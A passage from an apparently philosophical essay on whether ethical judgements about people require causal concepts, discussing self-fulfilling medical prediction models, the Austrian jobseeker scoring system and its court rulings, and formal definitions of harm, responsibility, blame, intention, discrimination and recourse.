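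Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It contained the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected a similar explanation for these two patterns.

This gives some support to the view that people with causal knowledge should check what a model has learned. But the people who caught the problem here could read the model's rules, and they inspected the whole model before anyone used it. A doctor who saw only a low score for one patient might not have noticed anything odd.

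### Predictions that make themselves come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model's predictions can remain accurate once it is in use, so checking their accuracy may not reveal the harm.

They imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the best chance of living another six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them get low scores and no treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

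Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. While the centre treated everyone, 100 of the 200 patients survived, and the model learned the correct survival rates of 60% and 40%. Once the centre treats only patients who score above 50%, which means those with slow tumours, 80 survive.

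The AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In this example, the AUC rose from 0.60 before the centre used the model to about 0.71 afterwards, so the model improved by this measure even though twenty more people died.

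The example doesn't depend on fast tumours. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, doctors used to treat everyone. If a treatment helps all patients and the centre withdraws it from those with poor prospects, those patients do worse. They already had low scores, so the scores then separate survivors from the others more sharply. In a real practice of this type, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid over-treating patients whose outlook is bad, on the grounds that more treatment would be futile. They may be right, but a good AUC is not evidence that more treatment would be futile.

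A hospital that monitors only accuracy might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a useful model. If doctors start giving preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, many of those people never have one. The model's AUC then falls because its predictions helped prevent heart attacks.

Calibration, another standard check, would have revealed a problem at the cancer centre, because only 20% of the patients with a score of 40% now live that long. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which changes treatment for the better must also lose its calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people to whom the treatment makes no difference. So a loss of calibration can indicate benefit as well as harm.

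The proofs cover a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The researchers also simulated this setting and found harmful self-fulfilling models at ordinary treatment effects, though this doesn't tell us how many hospitals have one. They recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares how their patients fare. This tests the decision directly and doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

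Researchers call a prediction "performative" when its use changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. A bank that forecasts a default may charge the borrower more interest, making the default more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads and so turn out wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite work by Perdomo and others on repeatedly retraining a model on data that its earlier versions have shaped. This process can settle on a model that predicts well under the conditions its own use has created, but such a model can still lead to bad decisions. If the cancer centre retrained its model, the new score for fast tumours would be 20% and the predictions would be well calibrated again, but the same patients would still go without treatment.

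### When a forecast is enough

Not every decision needs a new causal study. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The first decision requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain, while the second requires only knowing how likely rain is, because an umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everybody already knows that it keeps them dry.

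They make the distinction exact with a formula. Let $X_0$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi$ the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing slightly more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the action's direct value, given the outcome $Y$, and calculating it requires a forecast of $Y$. The second is the value of the action's effect on $Y$, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect whether it rains, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no value here unless it brings rain.

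Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little for a patient who dies within the year. The researchers studied 98,090 people who had the operation in 2010 and predicted which of them would die between one and twelve months afterwards. In that period, 4.2% of all the patients died, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk avoided 10,512 futile operations a year across the public insurance programme and freed $158 million for patients who would benefit. The change also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived, so even with a good forecast, people still face a hard choice about whose loss counts for more.

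The researchers in this study supplied the causal knowledge that the model lacked. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them. They relied on medical evidence that the surgery helps people who survive. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might have had the most to gain, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, didn't vary significantly with predicted risk. As with policy trees, people can settle the causal questions when they design the system, so a model's lack of causal concepts isn't always a defect in the decision.

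One can tell the cases apart by asking whether the decision would change the outcome that the model forecasts. If it wouldn't, a forecast is enough, provided that someone knows what the action is worth under each possible outcome. If it would, someone also has to know how much the action changes the outcome, and for whom.

Some cases fall in between. Kleinberg and colleagues count bail decisions as prediction problems. Detention does change whether a defendant commits a crime before trial, but the immediate effect is fairly obvious, because a person in a cell can't burgle a house. Its effect on the defendant's job or later behaviour is much less obvious, and a forecast of crime before trial doesn't cover it. Their list also includes finding the young people at highest risk in order to target help at them. This seems to fail the test, because the help is meant to change the outcome that the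 model forecasts. It would pass only if we already knew that the young people at highest risk gain the most from the help.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a forecast of how long someone will be out of work could help that person decide how much to save. Like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, this mostly requires a prediction, because saving has little effect on when a job turns up. Using the same forecast to hand out training places is closer to deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The office also needs to know whether training would help each person find work sooner.

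### The Austrian jobseeker scores

Austria's public employment service planned to do this on a national scale. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), describes how the system was meant to work. The software computed the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health problems, caring duties, occupation, career history, the regional job market and how long the person had been registered. It did not use motivation, debt, addiction or housing. It then put each person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

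*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reports that the justification for favouring the middle group was that expensive programmes do little for people at either extreme, which is a claim about effects. If the worked example also includes a group C, whose risk of staying unemployed falls from 10% to 8% with the course, the Austrian rule picks out group B, which is the right choice for preventing unemployment. But the score alone can't show that real jobseekers follow this pattern. If some people with poor prospects would have gained a great deal from training, the rule would have denied it to them, and the records would later have shown that they stayed unemployed, as predicted.

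Austrian law also does not clearly favour the goal of preventing as much unemployment as possible. According to the judgment, the statute governing the service requires it to be thrifty and efficient, but also to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. The dispute over groups A and B therefore exists within the law itself, and no estimate of the programmes' effects would resolve it.

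The system was never used long enough for anyone to see its effects. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) wrote that the service was using it as of 2020. But *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that the system had only a short pilot in autumn 2018 and never went live. This is consistent with the court's account that advisers were to start using it in January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited its use from January 2021 unless the service could show a proper legal basis.

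The legal argument that followed was largely about who was really making the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The employment service replied that its advisers would make the final decision, and in December 2020 a lower court agreed and lifted the ban. Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It relied on a judgment about credit scores from the EU's highest court, and held that a score can itself count as the automated decision if it plays the decisive part in the outcome, even when a human formally decides. The lower court therefore had to find out how much the score would have influenced advisers.

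On 1 September 2025 the lower court again sided with the service. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court held that advisers had kept full authority to decide and could override the score using other information, so the system was not prohibited automated decision-making. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound, an EU research agency, says that the ruling supports the system's "continued use", but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, at a loss of around 2.5 million euros, and does not intend to revive it.

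An adviser's power to override the score resolves the legal question, but it gives the adviser no information about whom a course would help. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, said after the ruling that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations of that time. A more powerful model might well predict employment better, but if it had the same target, it wouldn't provide that information either.

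## Which ethical judgements depend on causes?

If the employment office turns a jobseeker away, she could complain that the office harmed her, that a particular official is to blame, that somebody meant to keep her out, that the office discriminated against her, or that nobody listened to her before deciding. Some of these ethical complaints depend on causes much more than others, so it makes sense to test premise 1, that ethical judgement about people needs causal concepts, one concept at a time.

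### Harm

Philosophers usually define harm by a comparison, because a person who ends up badly off after an action might have been just as badly off anyway. On the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) builds on this account.

They illustrate it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One, which I'll call the mild drug, cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest.

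The other, the strong drug, cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. If each drug works equally well on people who would have lived and people who would have died, 100 patients fare as follows.

| Drug | Saved from the disease | Killed by the drug | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Strong | 40 | 10 | 80 |

The survival rates are identical, so a system that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either drug. Doctors prefer the mild one, according to Richens and colleagues, because nobody dies of it who would otherwise have lived. Their measure makes the difference explicit. Let $U_a$ be how well off a patient is after action $a$, and $U_{\bar a}$ how well off the same patient would have been after a default action $\bar a$, which here is no treatment. Then

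$$\text{expected harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a)\right]$$

and expected benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the mild drug has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while the strong drug has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. A system that gives harm any extra weight will choose the mild drug.

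Penalising risk doesn't have the same effect as penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and finds a trade that would add $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises harm may make this trade, but one that penalises variation in her return never will, however large the penalty. It may cancel the investment instead, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them.

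Richens and colleagues also prove a general result about "factual" objectives, which can be calculated from the situation, the action and the outcome, without asking what would have happened otherwise. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes arise can lead a system maximising it to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its developers retrain it. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. The proof needs fairly mild conditions, mainly that the person affected cares about the outcome and not only about which action the system takes.

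This is probably the best formal support for premise 1, but its scope is limited. The theorem shows that a bad environment exists for every factual objective, but not that a hospital is likely to become one. It also matters only to people who think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors will be indifferent between the two drugs, and needs to know only how each drug affects survival. That person still needs causal knowledge, but only about interventions.

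### What the person could have expected

The comparative account seems to give the wrong result when someone merely fails to help. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman has harmed him.

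Their solution is to add a default level of wellbeing, $d$. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person ends up below $d$;
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, $d$ is his wellbeing without them, and Batman does no harm by keeping them. Now suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. Then $d$ is plausibly higher, and Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs. The causal facts are the same in both versions. Richens and colleagues get similar verdicts by changing the default action rather than $d$.

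Suppose everyone agrees that the course would have got the refused jobseeker a job. The office harmed her by refusing her a place if she was entitled to one, but it may only have failed to benefit her if she wasn't. A causal model can estimate what the course would have done for her, but it can't establish what the office owed her.

Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about software that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall. The software misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies. His family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, so the fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Both sides can accept the same causal model and still disagree about $d$.

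They can also disagree about which alternatives were available. In another example from the same paper, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is injured. The manufacturer had given the system two options, to hit the fence or do nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would not have turned out even worse. With the manufacturer's two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If alerting Bob is added as an option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer's defence considers only the options it gave the system, and an official uses the same defence when he says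 that the form offered only "approve" and "refuse".

### When something else would have done the damage

The comparative account also fails in cases of pre-emption, where one event causes an outcome that another event would otherwise have caused. Suppose an office wrongly stops a man's benefit, and a computer fault would have stopped it a minute later anyway. He is no worse off than he would have been without the office's mistake, but most people would still say that the mistake harmed him.

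Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a more refined definition of causation, which lets us hold fixed some of what actually happened. The computer fault didn't stop the benefit, because the benefit had already ended. If we hold that fixed, the man would have kept his money had the office made no mistake, so the mistake counts as a cause.

Richens and colleagues instead let the user choose which causal paths to count. The user can consider the direct effect of the mistake, for example, and ignore that it prevented the fault. They defend allowing this choice with two stories that share the same equations. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob but that Alice did not harm the captive. Since the causal models are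 identical, no formula that uses only the model and the outcomes can give both verdicts. People ignore the larger theft that the first thief prevented, whereas Alice acted in order to prevent the death by torture.

Each team has a counterexample to the other's definition. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but a different sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed a man he could not have saved, because a rescue would have succeeded if one holds fixed that the second sniper never fired. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' definition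 implies that the doctor did no harm, which also seems wrong. Richens and colleagues can answer that the default here should be "no treatment", but someone must first recognise that the usual default gives the wrong answer.

So harm depends on causes, as premise 1 requires. But both definitions also need a default, and neither team offers a general method for choosing it. Both teams regard this flexibility as an advantage. That seems right to the extent that people disagree about what they owe each other, but a system using either definition would still depend on whoever set the default.

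### Responsibility when nobody made the difference

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the act. The test works badly when several people each do enough alone to bring about the outcome.

Suppose that a benefit stops if any official enters a ground for stopping it, and Anna and Boris each enter one at the same moment. If $A$ and $B$ represent their entries and $S$ represents the benefit stopping, then $S = \max(A, B)$, and all three variables equal 1. If either official had not entered a ground, the other's entry would still have stopped the benefit, so under the but-for test neither of them caused it to stop.

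Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the original definition of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001. Under this definition, an act is a cause if it passes the but-for test in some hypothetical setting of the other variables. A setting is allowed only if the outcome still occurs in it when the act stays in place, even if one restores any of the variables along the causal path to their actual values.

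To test Anna's entry, suppose that Boris had entered nothing. The benefit still stops because of Anna, and it would have continued if she had entered nothing either. Her entry is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to his. Chockler and Halpern then define the degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes that would make the act decisive. Anna's entry becomes decisive after one change, so her degree is 1/2, and so is Boris's. An act that was already decisive has a degree of 1, and an act that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

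Voting works the same way. If a panel of eleven votes 11 to 0 to stop a benefit, no single vote is decisive. Five members would have to switch, making the vote 6 to 5, before each remaining vote for stopping became decisive, so each member's degree is 1/6. If the actual vote is 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to eleven sixths in the first case and six in the second, so they aren't shares of a total, and a court couldn't use them directly to divide up compensation.

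The choice of definition sometimes matters. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, lets one hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Anna's entry is then only part of a cause, and the full cause is both entries together. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, adapt the degree of responsibility to this definition. It is still $1/k$, but $k$ is now the number of variables in the joint cause plus any that one has to hold fixed. The results are again 1/2 for the two officials and 1/6 for the unanimous panel.

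The versions disagree about Anna's degree of responsibility if her entry came first and had already stopped the benefit when Boris's arrived. Boris's entry is then not a cause under either version. Under the original version, Anna's degree is 1, because her entry is decisive if we hold fixed the fact that his had no effect, and holding that fixed changes nothing. Under the modified version it is 1/2, because facts held fixed also count. Chockler and Halpern also get 1/2 if they rule out as unreasonable a situation in which only Boris enters a ground and the benefit continues.

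Halpern had good reasons to revise the definition. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original definition, the 17 votes for A are causes of A's victory and the 2 votes for B are not. But adding a candidate C, for whom nobody votes, makes the votes for B causes of A's victory too, because if eight of A's supporters had switched to C, one B supporter also switching to C would have produced a tie. The modified definition avoids this result. Even so, Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

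There is some evidence that the measure matches how people judge responsibility. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which people judged how responsible individual members were for a group's result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their answers more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did. The experiments do not show whether people should assign responsibility this way.

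### Blame and what people knew

An official may cause a wrongful refusal without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting, given what they believed:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} P(s)\, r(s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the situations the person considered possible, and $r(s)$ is the person's degree of responsibility in each. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that a marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet has a degree of blame of 1 relative to his own beliefs, even though he did not cause the death.

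Suppose an official approves a recommendation to stop a benefit, and her approval is decisive. She believes there is a 10% chance that the claimant is entitled to the money. Her degree of blame for a wrongful stop is then 0.1. If the software's documentation, which she should have read, puts the chance at 40%, her degree of blame relative to what she ought to have believed is 0.4. The formula doesn't determine which number matters. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to consider what a person knew, should have known, or believed afterwards.

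They deliberately leave out intentions and the other options a person had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in both. To measure how blameworthy an action $a$ is for a bad outcome, they compare it with each alternative $a'$. Let $\delta$ be how much more likely the outcome is under $a$ than under $a'$, or zero if it is no more likely, and let $c$ be the cost of an action to the person who takes it. The degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

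$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

and the overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs excuse.

Suppose the official could have phoned the claimant first, which would have cut the probability of a wrongful stop from 0.3 to 0.1. If the call has no cost to her, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.2. If the cost is 2 and $N$ is 10, the degree falls to 0.16. The cost term accounts for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's choice, but people don't usually blame Bob for it.

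To apply this measure, we need to know only the probable effects of each available action, not what would have happened to this particular claimant. So judging whether an official behaved well can take less causal knowledge than judging whether she harmed someone.

### Intention: means and side effects

Two offices might both have application forms so long that many people give up. One uses long forms to save money by discouraging applicants, while the other needs the information and regrets that some people are put off. The effect on applicants may be the same, but most people would judge the first office more harshly.

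Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a rough test for separating intended outcomes from side effects. A person intends an outcome of their action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to whether that outcome occurred. An office that uses a long form only to save money would have no reason to keep it if it put nobody off, so the office intends people to give up. An office that needs the information would still keep the form, so the lost applicants are a side effect.

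The standard philosophical example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. A person who diverts it would do the same if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, so the trolley will still kill them unless it hits the man. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving the five. People typically judge the diversion less permissible in this version.

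Intention thus involves a counterfactual about a person's choice as well as causal knowledge about the world. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can calculate what the person would have chosen because they assume that people maximise expected utility and that we know what they value. An investigator usually doesn't know what a benefits office values, and would have to rely on memos, what managers said, and what the office did when it learned that people were giving up.

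### Discrimination

A simple test for discrimination is to change only the sex recorded in an application and see whether the score changes. This catches a system that uses sex directly but misses one that uses a close substitute. Suppose a score depends on months of continuous employment, and a woman has a two-year gap because she was looking after a child. Changing "female" to "male" on her form makes no difference, because the score doesn't use that field.

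Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a more demanding standard. With $A$ for sex, $X$ for the rest of the record and $\hat Y$ for the score, it requires that

$$P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

for every possible score $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. In other words, the score should have the same distribution in the actual world as in one where this person had been of the other sex and everything that follows from sex had changed accordingly. If the causal model implies that she would have had a gap of only two months as a man, her score would have been higher, and the system fails the test. If the model has no arrow from sex to career gaps, the same system passes.

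Someone still has to decide which influences are unfair. A lender might argue that a career gap affects a person's ability to repay, whatever caused the gap. One response is to forbid only the influences that run along certain causal paths, but the equations don't determine which paths to forbid.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the comparison itself, because one cannot switch a person's race or sex while holding everything else fixed. Part of being a woman in a given society may be that other people expect you to look after children, pay you less and read your assertiveness as rudeness. If so, this treatment is not a separate effect of sex, and it is unclear what to hold constant when imagining a woman as a man. Better data wouldn't settle that, because it depends on what the question means.

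Defenders of causal tests can reply that some related questions are clear. A researcher can give an employer's recruiters identical CVs with male or female names assigned at random. This measures the effect of the name on the recruiters, which is often what a court or an applicant wants to know. It doesn't show whether the rest of the CV already reflects earlier unfairness, and deciding which parts do may require a view about how society ought to treat women.

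Other judgements about discrimination need much less causal knowledge. A rule that says "no women" is discriminatory on its face, and the health-care audit by Obermeyer and colleagues needed no model of what race causes. Premise 1 therefore holds for only some accounts of discrimination, and the objection to switching race or sex is a reason to be wary of the account that relies most on causes.

### Telling someone what to change

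People whom a system rejects often want to know what they could do to get a different answer. Researchers call this "recourse". It requires causal knowledge about the world, because an applicant's actions may change several inputs at once. A developer can try different inputs to see which of them change the output, but this doesn't show how an action would change the inputs.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings, both in thousands, add up to at least 60. An applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 10, so she is 10 short. Changing one input at a time suggests that she needs 10 more of either. But if her savings are always a quarter of her income, raising her income by 8 also raises her savings by 2, so she needs to earn only 8 more to qualify.

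The lender can also recommend too small a change. If she moves to a cheaper town to save 10 more, but earns 5 less there, she will still be refused. To advise her reliably, the lender needs to know how her circumstances affect each other, as well as how the score depends on them.

A change that alters a decision may not alter what the decision is supposed to be based on. If a lender's score rewards people for having a landline, an applicant can get one installed without becoming any more likely to repay. Some changes would work, but nobody should ask for them. A causal model might correctly predict that a jobseeker would find work if she stopped looking after her mother, but it doesn't follow that the employment office should tell her to stop.

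### Judgements that need little causal modelling

Some ethical judgements depend mostly on what a person or institution did. Suppose two people with the same relevant facts on file apply for the same benefit on the same day, and the office accepts one and refuses the other. The office has been inconsistent, and an auditor can establish this by comparing the files. Deciding which facts are relevant may require causal knowledge, but the auditor can often look this up in the published rules.

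Judging whether someone broke a promise does not always require knowing what they caused. If an insurer promised that a doctor would review each claim, and no doctor did, it broke its promise even if a doctor would have reached the same decision. What the doctor would have decided affects only how much the customer lost. But some promises are about effects. If someone promised to get you a job, whether they kept the promise depends on whether they caused you to get one.

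The jobseeker's complaint that nobody listened to her also belongs here. If the rules entitle her to reply before the office decides, one can check whether it told her what it was considering and gave her time to answer. If hearings matter only because they make decisions more accurate, an official might fairly object that a hearing would have changed nothing, which is a counterfactual claim. But many people think that an institution owes a hearing, as a matter of respect, to anyone it is about to refuse. On that view, the office wronged her even if its answer would have been the same.

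Some prohibitions also work without much causal modelling. An official can follow the rules "don't take bribes" and "don't read applicants' private messages" without predicting anything. Other prohibitions, such as "don't kill", name an effect, and applying them can raise all the problems of pre-emption. People who think prohibitions are justified only by their consequences may be right that writing the rules required causal knowledge, but applying a rule doesn't require the same knowledge as writing it. A caseworker, for example, can use a policy tree without being able to estimate the effects of training.

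Premise 1 is therefore too broad. Judgements about harm, responsibility and intention need causal concepts, as do useful advice and some accounts of discrimination. But a system without those concepts could still detect an inconsistent decision, a broken promise or a failure to give someone a hearing, which are all common ways for an office to treat people badly.

### Norms inside judgements of cause

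A further complication is that people's judgements about causes already depend partly on their norms. In an example Hitchcock and Knobe discussed in 2009, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative staff may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving the receptionist with none when she needs to write down an important message. Both contributed equally to the shortage, but people tend to say that the professor caused the problem.

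Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation is that norms influence which alternatives people consider. It is more natural to imagine the professor obeying the rule than the assistant giving up a pen she was entitled to. A sceptic could reply that people asked about causes are really answering a question about blame. Either way, a reviewer who says that a claimant "caused" her own loss of benefit may be relying on a view about how claimants ought to behave.

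Formal theories have the same problem. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern argues that structural equations are not enough to determine what caused what, and adds a theory of what is normal. An example from his later paper shows why. A bodyguard puts an antidote in his client's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and never adds the poison. The client survives. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's action is part of a cause of the survival, together with the absence of poison. Halpern suggests that one can avoid this verdict by considering only situations at least as normal as what actually happened.

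Somebody also has to decide which variables to put in the model. Fearnley (2023), in *Norms and Causation in Artificial Morality*, considers this problem for artificial moral agents, which are systems built to make moral decisions. In her example, flowers die because the gardener didn't water them. They would also have lived if the singer Bono had watered them, so a model that includes his failure to do so will count it as a cause. Similarly, a model of a patient's unexpected death could include the night porter's failure to give a drug as well as the doctor's. The patient might have lived if the porter had given the drug, but it would be absurd to hold the porter responsible.

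Fearnley proposes that a model should include abnormal events and leave out normal ones. An event can be normal because it usually happens or because it follows a rule about what ought to happen. Bono not watering a stranger's flowers is normal in both senses, whereas the gardener's failure to water them was unusual and presumably broke her contract.

Her examples are easy because the two senses agree. The two senses conflict in an office where officials are supposed to phone claimants before stopping a benefit but hardly ever do. An engineer who went by what usually happens would leave the missing phone call out of the model, and the system would never identify it as a cause of a wrongly stopped benefit. To include it, the engineer has to know that officials ought to make the call.

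## Can a system trained on data come to represent causes?

The best argument for premise 2, that current AI models lack causal concepts, starts from the fact that the same data can fit several accounts of what causes what. If the data don't determine which account is right, a system that learns only from those data can't determine it either, whatever its size or design.

### What records leave open

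Suppose half the jobseekers in a town took a training course. A year later, everyone who took it has a job and nobody else does. With $X$ for taking the course and $Y$ for having a job, two models fit these records equally well:

- In the copying model, chance decides who takes the course, and the course decides who gets a job: $X = U$ and $Y = X$.
- In the hidden-coin model, one hidden factor decides both, and the course does nothing: $X = U$ and $Y = U$.

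Suppose the office now puts everyone on the course. Everyone gets a job if the copying model is right, but only half of them do if the hidden-coin model is right. Another million records wouldn't show which model is right, because both make the same predictions about those too.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three rungs of Pearl's ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. For any structural causal model, there is another that would produce the same records but different results in some experiment. For almost any model, there is another that would produce the same results in every experiment but give different answers to some counterfactual question. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution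 has zero probability of being an exception.

The proof constructs the rival models. A rival that matches the records can usually let a single hidden variable determine all the visible ones, as the hidden coin does, so that the visible variables no longer affect each other. A rival that also matches the experiments can be built by taking two settings of the hidden factors in which some outcome would respond differently, and swapping the responses with a small probability. The swap keeps the totals in every experiment the same but changes what would have happened to particular people.

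A correlation in the records can even be the opposite of the causal effect. In one of the chapter's examples, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have that symptom. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if nobody did. A system that mistook the difference in the records for the drug's effect would recommend the drug to everyone, which would reduce survival from 44% under the doctors' actual choices to 25%.

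### What a perfect trial leaves open

An experiment would expose the drug, and it would also distinguish the copying model from the hidden-coin model. It can't settle everything, though. Suppose another office holds a lottery for places on its course, and half the people in each group find work. This result fits a no-effect model, $Y = U$, where $U$ is a fair coin. It also fits a flipping model, $Y = X \oplus U$, in which the course reverses what would otherwise have happened. (The symbol $\oplus$ means that $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1.)

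| Hidden coin $U$ | Job without the course, either model | Job with the course, no-effect model | Job with the course, flipping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the flipping model, the course gets half the people a job and keeps the other half from getting one, perhaps because it takes up time they would have spent on applications. No experiment on $X$ and $Y$ can distinguish the two models, because half the people have jobs whatever the office does.

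If a woman lost the lottery and has no job, her coin must have landed on 0 in both models. If the no-effect model is right, she would be out of work even with a place on the course, but if the flipping model is right, a place would certainly have got her a job. So if the office should have given her a place, even a perfect trial can leave open whether its refusal harmed her. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a parallel case, in which a patient took a treatment and died, and point out that the answer may determine who is to blame.

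This limit applies to human caseworkers too. A caseworker who has read the trial report but knows nothing else about the woman can't tell whether the course would have helped her.

A trial often narrows the range of possible answers. In the earlier example of group B, 50% of people find work without the course and 80% with it. The course must therefore make the difference for at least 30 in every 100 people, and for at most 50, because only 50 would be out of work without it. If the office chose participants by lottery, the probability that a rejected and still unemployed member of group B would have found work with the course is between 60% and 100%. For group A, where the course raises employment from 20% to 22%, the range is 2.5% to 27.5%. The first range is entirely above 50% and the second entirely below it, so a court that asks only what is more likely than not could reach a verdict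 in both cases.

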